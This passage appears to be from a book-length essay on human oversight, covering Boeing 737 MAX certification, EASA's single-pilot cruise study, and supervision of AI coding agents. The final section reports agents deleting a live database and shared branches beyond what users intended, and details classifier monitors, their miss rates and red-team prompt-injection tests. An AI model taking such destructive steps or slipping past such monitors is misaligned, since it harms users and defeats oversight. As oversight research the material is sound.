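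This stopped MCAS, but it also disabled the switches the crew needed to take the load off the column. The trim wheel gets harder to turn as speed rises and as the stabiliser moves further from its proper position, and the engines were still at takeoff thrust. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up trim inputs, which suggests the crew had switched the electric trim back on. MCAS acted again five seconds later, and the aircraft crashed with 157 people on board.

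JATR found that the training course for MAX pilots did not cover how speed affects the trim wheel. Boeing's engineering simulator also did not reproduce the force needed to turn the wheel.

| What the assessment assumed | What happened on the accident flights |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise the unwanted movement | It came together with a false stall warning and conflicting displays |
| They immediately trim away the extra force | The Lion Air crew did so repeatedly but not to the end; the Ethiopian captain did so only in part |
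| They follow the runaway stabiliser checklist | The Lion Air crew did not; the Ethiopian crew cut off the trim with the aircraft still out of balance |
| A single false reading is therefore not catastrophic | A single false reading started both sequences |

### How much depended on the crews

Some of the blame fell on the pilots. The Indonesian investigators listed the Lion Air crew's handling of the aircraft, checklists and communication among nine contributing factors, and noted that the same weaknesses had appeared in training. The NTSB (2022) wanted the Ethiopian authorities' final report to cover the crew's performance in more detail, and published its comments itself after the authorities left them out.

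More skilful crews might have saved both aircraft, as the crew of 28 October saved theirs. But the assessment assumed that any trained crew would respond promptly and correctly, and gave no probability that the response would fail. Boeing also assumed that MAX pilots would be experienced 737 NG pilots, and used this to argue for keeping parts of the older cockpit. The Ethiopian first officer, however, had gone directly to the MAX. US airlines generally required 1,500 hours of experience, while some other countries accepted copilots with only a commercial licence.

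In its 2019 report, the NTSB examined whether the assessment had described pilots realistically, rather than analysing the pilots' actions. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses. Its seven recommendations included reviewing the same assumption on other airliners. It also noted that a 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry had found that no method existed for evaluating the probability of human error in using a particular design. The FAA's 1996 team had reported much the same gap.

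### Decisions between the crashes

The FAA and Boeing had more than four months between the accidents. On 6 November 2018 Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false angle-of-attack readings, and the next day the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. The order described the warnings crews might see and instructed them to use the runaway stabiliser checklist and leave the electric trim off. It did not name MCAS, and many pilots first learned of the system from a message Boeing sent a few days later. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on redesigning the software.

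In December 2018 an FAA risk analysis estimated that, without a permanent fix, the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. According to Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, the analysis assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly within ten seconds. The FAA was now allowing for some failures, but it had little evidence for such a low rate. The false reading was known to have activated MCAS on two flights, one of which had crashed. If one crew in a hundred fails, the chance of at least one failure on two flights is about 2 percent. The FAA could reasonably hope that its order would improve the odds, but the Ethiopian crew followed the central instruction and still crashed.

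An earlier case also gave reason to doubt that a change to the manual would be enough. After a Helios Airways 737 crashed in 2005, the FAA ordered crews to put on their oxygen masks whenever the cabin altitude warning sounded. The warning later sounded on a major US airline's 737 while an FAA inspector was in the cockpit, and the crew did not put on their masks. In 2008 the FAA added a briefing before the first flight of the day. JATR suggested similar briefings for other emergency changes. It also suggested that after a fatal crash the FAA consider accepting only 10 to 25 percent of the usual risk while it waits for a permanent repair.

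The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after many other regulators had already acted.

### What Boeing withheld

Boeing had commercial reasons to present MCAS as a minor addition. It wanted 737 NG pilots to qualify for the MAX with a short course and no simulator session. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required a simulator session. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as part of the speed trim system, because calling it a new function might lead to more certification work and training.

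In early 2016, around the time Boeing expanded MCAS, it removed the description of the system from the draft crew manual. The FAA group responsible for training requirements therefore did not fully know what MCAS did. In January 2021, Boeing admitted in a settlement with the US Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group about MCAS's extension to low speeds. The government prosecuted one of them, Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

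The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also described a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault and considered the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing did not share this result with the FAA. The MAX was also supposed to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the alert did not work on most of the aircraft. Boeing discovered this in 2017 but did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash. A working alert might have helped technicians identify the faulty sensor on 28 October.

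The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which is harsher than the technical reviews. It blames Boeing's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It also notes that both organisations had suggested the MAX complied with the regulations, and it treats the two crashes of a compliant aircraft as proof that the regulatory system was broken. Two crashes alone do not prove that, since no standard prevents every accident. The technical panel provides stronger evidence because it shows which steps of the assessment failed and that the rules permitted most of them.

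### What the assessment would have missed anyway

Even if Boeing had fully disclosed the design of MCAS, an FAA engineer who applied the standard method could have reached the same rating. The four-second response time came from FAA guidance. Manufacturers did not have to include other alarms when they tested a pilot's reaction to a fault. The changed-product review did not cover the unchanged sensors, and a system whose failure was rated "major" could depend on a single sensor. The Indonesian investigators also concluded that the assumptions about crews were consistent with industry guidelines but incorrect.

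Another part of the analysis could have led even a well-informed reader to miss the problem. Boeing had considered the case in which one angle-of-attack sensor failed completely while the other gave a false reading, and had rated it catastrophic. It therefore thought it had covered the worst case. It did not examine the effects of a single false reading, or update the analysis when it added MCAS.

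The ten-second simulator test is different because it directly contradicted the assumed response time. If Boeing had reported it, the FAA would have had a specific reason to question the rating. JATR also thought that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a separate analysis of its unusual use of the stabiliser. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators, as it had at Nagoya. Concealment therefore seems to have removed a good chance of finding the error, but the standard method gave nobody a reason to look for it.

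### Leaving certification work to the manufacturer

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf. Most aviation authorities delegate in some form, since manufacturers have far more specialists. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this role. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, some of whom had limited experience with the MAX's key technical features.

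The FAA initially let Boeing accept about 40 percent of the MAX's certification plans and later delegated more. At first it kept responsibility for the safety documents related to MCAS, but it later delegated those too. Some FAA staff had heard of MCAS, but the information was scattered among many documents and separate groups. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegated engineers, who generally had to raise problems inside the company before they could go to the FAA.

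JATR said that the extent of delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays involved. It believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. Polek (2019), in *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, quotes Boeing as saying it was committed to working with the FAA on the recommendations. Two weeks later, Boeing (2019) commended the Indonesian investigators for their work.

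### The redesign and the law of 2020

The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020. In its review, the FAA (2022) identified MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the amount it moved the stabiliser as safety issues. The new software compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. MCAS now activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it with the column. The FAA also required simulator training. With these changes, a single false reading should no longer require a fast response from the crew.

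In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act to change the certification process. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can change the flight path without a command from the pilot. The FAA must approve each employee to whom it delegates work. It must also check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates approval of that feature. Safety assessments of significant changes to existing aircraft must use realistic response times, consider effects on the whole aircraft, and stay up to date as the design changes. Congress also told the FAA to work with foreign regulators to improve the changed-product rule.

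The FAA carried out some of these reforms years after the law passed. In April 2024 it required manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, which are formal programmes for finding and controlling hazards. In August 2024 it revised its general rule on system safety assessments, using recommendations an advisory group made in 2001. The revised rule does not specify how long a pilot should take to respond, so manufacturers and regulators still need evidence for each case.

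Congress weakened one of its own requirements. The 2020 law gave manufacturers two years to certify aircraft that still lacked a modern crew-alerting system. Boeing was going to miss this deadline for two more versions of the MAX, and argued that pilots would be safer if all MAX cockpits worked alike. In December 2022 Congress exempted both versions, but required Boeing to add another check on angle of attack and a way to silence a false stall warning, and to fit both features to MAX aircraft already in service.

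The law also set up an expert panel to examine Boeing's delegated certification work and safety culture. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing still gave pilots too little say in the design of its aircraft and too little weight to human factors, the study of how people use and misuse equipment.

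## Leaving one pilot at the controls in cruise: an extension that was examined first

Airlines often put three or four pilots on their longest flights so that two can fly while the others sleep. European rules require two pilots at the controls of all jet airliners and any other airliner with more than nine passenger seats, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Between 2019 and 2022, Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA for approval to have one pilot fly large aircraft alone during cruise while the other rested, Travel Tomorrow reports.

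### A longer nap and more automation

Manufacturers and regulators call this extended minimum-crew operations. Both pilots would be in the cockpit for takeoff and landing. During cruise, one could leave to rest for up to two and a half hours, including the time needed to wake up and hear what had happened. The autopilot would have to be on, with no serious faults and no bad weather expected. The aircraft would alert the resting pilot if its speed, attitude or altitude left the normal range, and the pilot flying could end the rest period at any time.

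European guidance already lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to become fully alert, and larger crews brief each other when they change places. The manufacturers proposed more than doubling the time one pilot spends alone at the controls. New equipment would compensate by reducing the pilot's work, helping to handle failures and detecting whether the pilot had fallen ill.

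The change would let airlines fly some longer routes with two pilots instead of three or four, and could ease a pilot shortage, according to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*. A twelve-hour flight would take up 24 hours of pilots' time with two pilots, compared with 36 with three. But Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, expected no economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' duty hours. The researchers found no sign of plans to do so.

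### A list of what the second pilot does

EASA was initially open to the idea. It opened a rulemaking task to develop rules that would allow it, provided flying stayed at least as safe as with two pilots. It also commissioned a study, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, of whether the new arrangement could meet that condition.

The researchers began by dividing 26 situations in cruise into steps, including a routine radio call, a storm on the flight path and a fire. For each step, *Report on Baseline Risk Framework for eMCOs* (Roelen, 2023) lists the tasks of both pilots and the aircraft under the current arrangement, and then under the proposed one.

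| Step | With two pilots at the controls | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the storm | Both, each alerting the other | Pilot flying |
| Discuss a new path with air traffic control | Pilot monitoring | Pilot flying |
| Select the new path | Pilot flying | Pilot flying |
| Check the selection | Pilot monitoring | Nobody |
| Carry out the change | Pilot flying | Pilot flying |
| Monitor the change | Pilot monitoring | Nobody |
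| Inform the cabin crew | Pilot monitoring | Pilot flying |

The pilot flying takes over two of the second pilot's tasks, the radio call and the message to the cabin crew. Two others, both checks, are no longer done. A workload assessment would count the added tasks but not the missing checks, because those take up nobody's time. Roelen's list shows the missing checks as gaps, which the manufacturers would have to fill with equipment or a new procedure.

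The team then looked for evidence on each gap by reviewing earlier research, interviewing manufacturers, surveying pilots across Europe and running two simulator experiments. The A320 simulator experiment covered fatigue, boredom and waking up, and the A350 experiment covered normal flying and failures. Roelen had planned to give each event a probability and calculate the risk of every outcome. The final report instead compares the situations in words, so it does not estimate how much safety an airline would lose.

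### Gaps that nobody could fill

In the A320 experiment, pilots flying alone in a normal cruise rated their workload as comfortable or lower. But 80 percent of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Pilots also said they were bored throughout. The solo period lasted up to five times the half-hour that Bainbridge gave as the limit of effective watching.

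A pilot has a good chance of noticing when a colleague in the next seat falls asleep or becomes ill. In a 1971 simulator study of subtle incapacitation, the other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to detect it, with an average of a minute and a half. A colleague can see closing eyes, sweat or a strange input, and can ask a question. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect the same range of problems. Brain and heart sensors would be too intrusive for pilots to accept, and eye trackers may not work reliably in all lighting or through sunglasses. Software that looks for illogical inputs has few inputs to check in cruise, when a healthy pilot may touch nothing for a long time.

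A member of the cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes. If the pilot is equally likely to fall ill at any moment, the crew member would discover the illness after seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as the colleague took. The crew member might also miss subtle confusion, and cargo flights usually have no cabin crew.

A resting pilot is slow to take over. People think less clearly just after waking, an effect called sleep inertia, which earlier research suggests can last up to 35 minutes. The experimenters therefore barred the woken pilot from acting or taking part in decisions for 15 minutes. Most pilots in the A350 experiment had difficulty following this rule, and several called it unrealistic, especially if the woken pilot was the captain. Some emergencies also leave no time for a 15-minute wait. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person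 has about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness in which to put on an oxygen mask, and the resting pilot would first have to wake up.

One result favoured the proposal, as crews who had just ended a solo period handled an engine fire as well as other crews did. However, few crews took part, and the fire started after the second pilot was awake and back in the cockpit. The crews also said they found it hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest.

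Cross-checking had no general substitute. An aircraft system could check some predictable tasks, but the pilot would have to check the rest of their own work. During a simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the choice only after the second pilot returned. One error is not enough to estimate how often this would happen, but cross-checks are meant to catch this kind of mistake.

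The second pilot also allows the other to leave and use the toilet. A pilot flying alone has to stay strapped in, but healthy pilots go only a little more than two hours between toilet breaks on average. Many would therefore need to leave their seat before the two and a half hours were over, when the only possible replacement might still be asleep.

### EASA's decision and the position in late 2026

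In June 2025 Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate equal safety. EASA agreed, "with the current cockpit design taken as a reference", and said it would need better technology and more research before exploring the idea further. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported the outcome as a pause, not a rejection. Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* reported that EASA had already moved its target date from 2027 to 2030 that January.

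EASA decided to concentrate on what it calls the smart cockpit, with equipment that reduces workload and monitors whether pilots are alert and well. Airlines would first use this equipment with two pilots on board, and EASA would consider smaller crews only if data from those flights showed a safety benefit. This order lets an airline compare the monitor's alarms with what the second pilot notices, and so estimate the monitor's miss rate before anyone's life depends on it. But serious incapacitation is rare, so the comparison would mostly cover drowsiness.

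Even this work has stalled. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists the study as completed but the rulemaking task, whose title now includes smart cockpits, as "on hold". The two-pilot rule remains in force. EASA is nevertheless preparing for more automation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the agency was moving towards specific requirements for AI in different areas of aviation.

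In May 2026 EASA also tightened its advice on much shorter absences. After a Germanwings copilot alone in the cockpit deliberately crashed an A320 in 2015, EASA recommended that airlines keep two authorised people there at all times. A year later it let airlines decide after assessing the risks. EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) restores the original recommendation, citing cases in which the remaining pilot became incapacitated. National authorities may accept a different policy only if the airline demonstrates equal safety. The second person can be a flight attendant, who could call for help but not check the flying. The recommendation is not binding, and EASA still considers the overall likelihood of incapacitation very low.

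### What manufacturers and unions wanted

Both sides had a stake in the result. Manufacturers could sell aircraft on the prospect of lower crew costs, although Airbus emphasised that pilots could organise their time in the cockpit better. Pilots' unions faced job losses among their members. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents European pilots, argued that putting economic gains first tends to harm safety. *Safety Starts With 2*, from the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), calls smaller crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation" and warns that cuts to cabin and ground staff would follow.

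The study supports the unions' main safety objections, but not their demand for two pilots at every stage of every flight permanently, since it left open whether future equipment could be adequate. *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (Simons, Maher and colleagues, 2025), written by medical specialists, raises similar doubts about incapacitation sensors. The article is not fully independent support, because Simons had worked on the EASA study as a subcontractor.

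The researchers had judged today's cockpit, not the better one that the manufacturers proposed, and the manufacturers could fairly object to this. But the manufacturers had not given them details of the new systems, and Rutten and colleagues repeatedly wrote that they could not estimate how well those systems would work. Companies have commercial reasons to keep unfinished designs secret, but under EASA's condition, a system that nobody could examine did not count as a replacement for a pilot.

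The review was less open than its published reports might suggest. Its consultation group included manufacturers, airlines, regulators and pilots' associations. But EASA considered the subject sensitive and kept the project away from conferences and social media, according to *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025). Only 28 people attended the final event, which the project had planned to open to the public.

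### Who had to prove the case

Accidents are too rare to have shown whether one pilot in cruise is as safe as two. The FAA's 1996 team had made a similar argument about cockpit features. Suppose two-pilot crews lose one aircraft in cruise every ten million flights. To show with 95 percent confidence that a lone pilot does no worse, airlines would need about 30 million flights with one pilot at the controls in cruise and no such accident. Opponents would also need a great many flights to prove the change harmful. If neither side can produce the data, the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof.

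The FAA once put that burden on the doubters. Some versions of the Cessna Citation, a small business jet, require two pilots, and in 1984 the FAA began granting exemptions that let one pilot fly them. It answered safety concerns by saying that no data specifically showed a loss of safety, and it expected the exemptions to save operators money. The FAA ended the exemptions in September 2026. Its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) cites safety concerns and widespread violations of the conditions. Two operators' groups then asked the FAA to release its data, Ryan (2026) reported in *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*. This history shows that an exemption justified by a lack of evidence of harm can last more than forty years, although the violations do not show that a lone pilot who follows the conditions is unsafe.

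EASA's approach can also delay a change that would have been an improvement. If the 1981 presidential task force had demanded the same proof for two-pilot crews, airlines might have kept the flight engineer for many more years with no clear gain in safety. The approach also doesn't apply this test to the existing arrangement. European guidance already allows one pilot to take a 45-minute nap, which also leaves the other with no one to check their work.

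A list like Roelen's also records what the second pilot is supposed to do, which may be more than the second pilot actually does. Both pilots are supposed to detect a deviation from the target airspeed, but at Amsterdam three pilots failed to notice one for 24 seconds. A fair test would compare the miss rate of new equipment with that of real second pilots, but the study had the pilots' miss rate only for incapacitation, from the simulator tests of 1971.

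## Asking people to approve and review the work of coding agents

Researchers have better measurements of what people miss when they supervise coding agents, which are AI agents that write and change software. The people supervising them rely mainly on two older procedures, permission prompts and code review.

A permission prompt suits an assistant that proposes a few actions an hour, because the developer can read each command, remember the task, and consider what the command might damage. Code review also works best when changes arrive at the speed people write them. A developer submits each finished change as a pull request, a set of proposed edits that a colleague reads before anyone merges it into the shared code. When people wrote all the code, the reviewers were mostly fellow programmers, so the amount to read could not grow much faster than the number of readers.

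### What an approval rate shows

Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked users by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It reports that users accepted 93 percent of the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent and infers that many users click through by reflex.

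People may well approve coding agents' commands without checking them carefully, but a high approval rate is poor evidence of this. If an agent proposed 1,000 commands and two were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 998 of them.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands refused | Harmless commands refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every danger | 2 of 2 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Approves everything | 0 of 2 | 0 | 100% |
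| Refuses only steps they find unnecessary | 0 of 2 | 30 | 97% |

The third reviewer has the same approval rate as Claude Code's users and seems the most critical of the three, but approves both dangerous commands. The first two differ completely in what they catch, yet their approval rates are only 0.2 percentage points apart.

The example may also explain why people stop reading the commands. If each command takes 15 seconds to understand, the perfect reviewer spends more than four hours finding two dangerous ones. A session with 50 prompts has a 90 percent chance (0.998⁵⁰) of containing no dangerous commands. Like a pilot with a reliable instrument, the developer learns from experience that checking closely rarely reveals a problem.

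Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can carry out almost any instruction. Sixty-two percent had at some time bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. The 97 percent figure therefore covers only the prompts that users had not turned off.

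*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes what can happen without a check. The engineer Alexey Grigorev let Claude Code make and carry out changes to a website from start to finish. The agent should only have removed duplicates, but because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, it deleted the live site and its database, which held years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from his hosting company and wrote that he had relied on the agent too much.

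Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented before starting work, 13 times the rate for individual commands. Approving a plan is a single decision about what the user wants, and it comes when the user has to think about the task anyway. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this rate does not show how many dangers people catch either.

Even an attentive user may lack the knowledge to judge a command. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on the code. The agent found matching branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them. The command was ordinary, and to judge it the user would have had to know that it affected more than their own computer and whether colleagues still needed those branches. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute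 Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that for this reason approval prompts can offer only the appearance of supervision. A person can intervene usefully only if they know what the system can do, can see what it is doing, and have real control over it. They also think that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones.

### A dangerous command shown to 1,053 testers

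Researchers can measure how many dangerous commands people catch only if they know which commands are dangerous. In 2026 Anthropic ran a seeded test with 1,053 professional testers, who were hired through a research vendor and knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran.

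The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. They refused about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check built by Anthropic blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, and its block rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to reconstruct the whole comparison.

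| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers' review added little to the automated check, much as the third pilot added little at Amsterdam. The testers refused 15 percent of the commands that the automated check blocked but only 5 percent of those it allowed. With both checks in place, 110 dangerous commands would still have gone through, compared with 116 for the automated check alone. The testers and the automated check probably missed many of the same commands because some are harder to recognise as dangerous, for people and machines alike.

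The test has several limits. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the result while announcing that the automated check would replace the prompt. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no project of their own to lose, and some may reasonably have assumed that nothing there could do harm. A developer with access to a company's customer database has more reason to be careful. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more attentive. Part of the decline during a session could be because testers who approve without reading reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

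However, only a very large bias would reverse the result. Even if developers working on their own projects caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still miss 46 percent. The test is also the clearest example so far of a quiet failure. The prompts appeared, people answered them, and a manager checking the log would have seen a complete record of approvals.

### Replacing the prompt with an automated check

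Anthropic calls the automated check auto mode. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and small-team subscriptions, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend auto mode to most Claude apps. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar feature in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, that passes the final approval to a separate reviewer agent.

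Anthropic explains how auto mode worked in March. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, went ahead without a check. So did edits inside the project folder, because developers can inspect and undo those later. Everything else went to a classifier, an AI model that decided whether to allow or block each action. It first gave a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer was to block, the classifier evaluated the action again with step-by-step reasoning, which cleared most false alarms.

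The classifier received the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic did not want them to lead the classifier to a bad decision. The classifier also did not receive the files and web pages that the agent had read. An attacker can hide instructions in such material, a technique called prompt injection. A separate program scanned the material and warned the agent about anything suspicious.

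When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to go beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Miss rate on the 52 real cases |
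|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| With the second, slower decision | 0.4% | 17% |

The second decision makes the system bearable to use by reducing the false alarms in the example of 1,000 commands from about 85 to four, but it also lets more dangerous commands through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history.

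The classifier missed about nine of the 52 cases, or 17 percent, but the sample is so small that the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. The way Anthropic collected the cases matters more than their number. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set could not include dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier's score therefore covers only the kinds of danger that people had already recognised.

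In March, Anthropic recommended auto mode to people who would otherwise skip the prompts. It wrote that switching was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action, and that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". By August it described auto mode as safer than the way a typical user handles prompts. Both statements can be true if careful reviewers are rare, as the seeded test suggests. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

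The comparison in the seeded test also assumes that the agent does the same amount of work under both checks. The miss rate for people, 86.4 percent, is about eight times the automated check's 11 percent. If the agent attempted eight times as many dangerous actions because nobody was slowing it down, about as many would get through as before. Nothing suggests that this has happened, and among business customers, auto mode users produced about 25 percent more pull requests. But Anthropic promotes the mode as a way to leave agents running for hours, and if agents attempt more dangerous actions in that time, more will get through in total at the same miss rate.

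### Who checks the checker

When a classifier replaces the person approving commands, its mistakes can also go unnoticed. A user who answers every prompt at least has a chance to see each command, but a user in auto mode sees few of them and may learn that the classifier allowed a harmful one only after it has done damage.

Seeded tests can be repeated much more cheaply on software than on people, and Anthropic has paid outsiders to run some. Over two weeks, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. Apollo then retested it, partly with attacks Anthropic had never had access to. Among those, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed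 and missed about 2 percent of the ones the old version had caught. Over all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Apollo had designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

A second outside test shows how easily a good result can be credited to the wrong safeguard. The company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts at prompt injection against three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. But with the permission checks bypassed, the success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still only 0.09 percent. The models resisted nearly all of these attacks by themselves, so the test is little evidence of what auto mode adds. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the automatic reviewer reduced the success rate from 19 to about 6 percent. OpenAI released a newer version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published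 the results.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by having an AI model grade sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the seeded test, but users had chosen their own mode and may have given the agent different kinds of work. Also, if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more often in auto mode, that alone would make auto mode look safer.

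Each of these tests relies on a list of dangerous actions that can go out of date, as the one used to test the airline clerk did. A classifier that scores well on the current list could miss the mistakes that later agents make, unless someone keeps adding cases from real incidents.

### Experienced users interrupt more often

People can also supervise an agent without approving each step, by watching it work and stopping it when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) suggests that Claude Code users move towards this as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40 percent. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, in about 9 percent of turns, up from 5 percent. A turn is the work the agent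 does between one user message and the next.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent, but in a different way. If they had stopped caring, interruptions should have fallen. But there are other possible explanations, including some that Anthropic offers. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction, and new users rarely need to interrupt because approval prompts already stop the agent.

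In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is specifically to stop something dangerous, though some of the "excessive" cases may have involved risky actions. So the interruption rate, like the approval rate, counts what people do but doesn't measure what they miss.

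Interrupting works best when an agent goes wrong gradually. It comes too late to stop a single command that deletes something in a fraction of a second, and some actions, such as sending an email to a customer, cannot be undone afterwards. Irreversible actions seem to be uncommon. Anthropic estimated that they made up 0.8 percent of agents' actions through its public programming interface.

On the same interface, 87 percent of actions in the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67 percent in the most complex ones. Claude classified the actions itself and tended to overestimate involvement. Anthropic concluded that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anything safer. The company would benefit from not having such a rule, but its seeded test six months later supports the argument.

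### Code review after output doubled

Permission prompts cover what an agent does while it works, and code review covers the result. Until recently, researchers had little evidence on how well code review works when AI writes most of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. The researchers had access to the company's records of 196,212 pull requests and of who used which AI tool.

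The company reached the goal in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, and by then the company labelled about 90 percent of all pull requests as AI-authored. The developers do not seem to have raised the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

Because the company had also grown, the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of people reviewing them rose by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that human reviewers looked at fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer, which He and colleagues call substantive review, fell from about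 39 to 21 percent.

Applying these shares to the growth in volume shows roughly what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without a comment. Some of those reviewers may have read every line and found nothing to say, but as with the silent mode checks at Turkish Airlines, there is no way to tell from the record.

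The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, though one might expect more faulty code to get through. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, authors were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues consider this evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it counts in the company's favour. Perhaps the AI reviewers catch as many faults as the people did, or perhaps much of the earlier reviewing never caught many.

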